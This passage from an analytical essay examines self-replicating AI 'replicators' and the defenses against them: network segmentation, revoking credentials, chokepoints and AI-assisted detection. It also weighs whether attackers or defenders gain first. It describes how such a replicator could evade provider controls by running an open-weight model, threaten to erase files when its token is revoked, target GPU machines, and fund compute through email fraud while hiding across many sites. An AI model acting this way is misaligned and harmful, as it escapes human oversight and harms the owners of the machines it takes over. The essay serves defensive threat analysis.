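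Some defenses do not depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will choose. One is dividing a network into separate parts, which protected much of WPP from NotPetya. Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero trust", in which machines check every connection, even those from inside the same network. A capable replicator might find a way across these barriers, but it would need an extra attack for each one, and each attempt would give defenders another chance to notice it.

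Cancelling stolen passwords and access tokens works against all copies at once. The Guan worm's copies shared passwords, so changing them would have blocked many of its routes at once. But defenders have to be careful about the order of their steps, because one version of Shai-Hulud erased files when its token was revoked. A replicator could choose to make the same threat only where the files were valuable.

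Chokepoints would help less than they did against Shai-Hulud, which needed a registry that GitHub controlled. A worm with its own open-weight model has no AI provider that could refuse its requests or close its account. Internet providers could still block traffic, and cloud companies could disconnect the GPUs they rent out. This would take cooperation between companies in many countries, as the response to Conficker did, but defenders would be less certain which machines to disconnect.

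If AI replicators remain as slow as the laboratory versions, defenders would have more time to respond. In the simulation in *Internet Quarantine*, defenders had to disconnect each infected machine within about 20 minutes to contain the worm. The same calculation gives about a day and a half for a replicator that doubles once a day. People can react in that time, but only if they know that the machine is infected, so the quality of detection would matter more than the speed of the response against a slow replicator.

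AI could also improve detection. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with NCSC, lists threat detection and system hardening among the tasks that defenders could speed up with AI. According to Futurescot, NCSC imagines "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain break-ins as they happen. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch flaws. Clark proposes releasing defensive agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. Such agents could make mistakes on machines whose owners never agreed to host them, and NCSC's David Chismon thinks that autonomous defense is not yet mature enough to rely on.

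### Who gains first

Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Halstead and Righetti agree. They say AI helps both sides find flaws faster and speeds up the writing of both exploits and patches. It does less to speed up the installation of patches, which depends on millions of owners. They expect a more capable new model to raise the risk for the two weeks to three months most owners take to install the resulting patches.

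In the longer run, developers can use the same models to find flaws in their software before they release it, while attackers do not yet have the code. Halstead and Righetti think defenders might begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. They call the final outcome ambiguous because it depends on how many flaws remain to be found and how much new software people write.

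It also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they do, defenders can make the attackers' stored flaws useless by patching what they find. If different models or instructions lead to different flaws, attackers will always have some that the defenders missed.

Giving defenders a new model before everyone else can help them. Halstead and Righetti asked about a four-month head start before open-weight release, and both groups' median answers implied that this would lower the risk. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough. If owners take up to three months to install patches, software developers would have only a month to find and fix the flaws.

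The long-run argument is strongest for software that people replace. Many machines stayed infected with Conficker for years after better versions of Windows were available, and devices such as cameras may never get an update. Old machines would remain vulnerable to a replicator even if new software became very secure. But few of them have the hardware to run a large model, so infecting them would extend the replicator's reach more than its computing power.

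Other analysts are reluctant to say whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, considered how AI would affect each, and concluded that no single answer applies to the whole field. The defenders' advantages on the list include designing their own networks and being able to observe them, which would also hold against a replicator. Another is that attackers risk escalation, which restrains a government but would do little to restrain a program acting on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the balance will depend partly on choices people still have to make, such as who gets access to the most capable models.

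### Vulnerable machines and computing power

A replicator that can attack Linux servers, Windows computers and cameras avoids the limit that confined Witty to the users of one program. But unlike every recorded worm, it needs somewhere to run a large model, and that need could limit its spread just as the number of vulnerable machines limited earlier worms.

A replicator could grow much faster by searching for machines with suitable GPUs. Suppose one GPU supports the capture of *a* machines a day, and a fraction *g* of captured machines have a suitable GPU. The replicator's computing power then grows at a rate of *ag* a day. The Guan worm, with about two GPUs for each run, spread to some 20 machines in a week, so *a* was about 1.5 in a network where every machine had a weakness. If *a* were 1 in the real world and one captured machine in 50 had a suitable GPU, computing power would double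 every 35 days. If searching for GPUs raised that share to one in five, it would double every three and a half days.

In this calculation, capturing a million office computers without GPUs adds nothing to the rate of growth. GPU owners could therefore slow a replicator considerably by protecting their own machines, which are a small share of the world's computers. Many of these machines belong to cloud companies and research centres, which have more security staff than an ordinary office. But a replicator may be harder to notice there, because a GPU running a language model looks normal.

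An AI replicator could buy computing power as well as steal it. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered AI agents that earn money, for example through email fraud, and spend it on computing power. METR saw no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale, and thought that authorities would struggle to find them if they were spread over many hidden sites. The argument was about what future systems might do, since no one had yet shown an AI system breaking into a machine and installing itself there.

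The later experiments with captured GPUs and household devices support METR's view that a replicator could obtain computing power, but none tested whether it could support itself with money it earned. A replicator that rents GPUs also has to pay a company that can ask who the customer is and close the account.

Computing power may also become more expensive. Clark reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a GPU able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. Higher prices would give owners more reason to check whether somebody else was using their chips. A replicator would also find it harder to rent chips, unless it could earn enough to pay for them by doing the same work. But each stolen GPU would be worth more, both to the replicator and to anyone who released it for profit.
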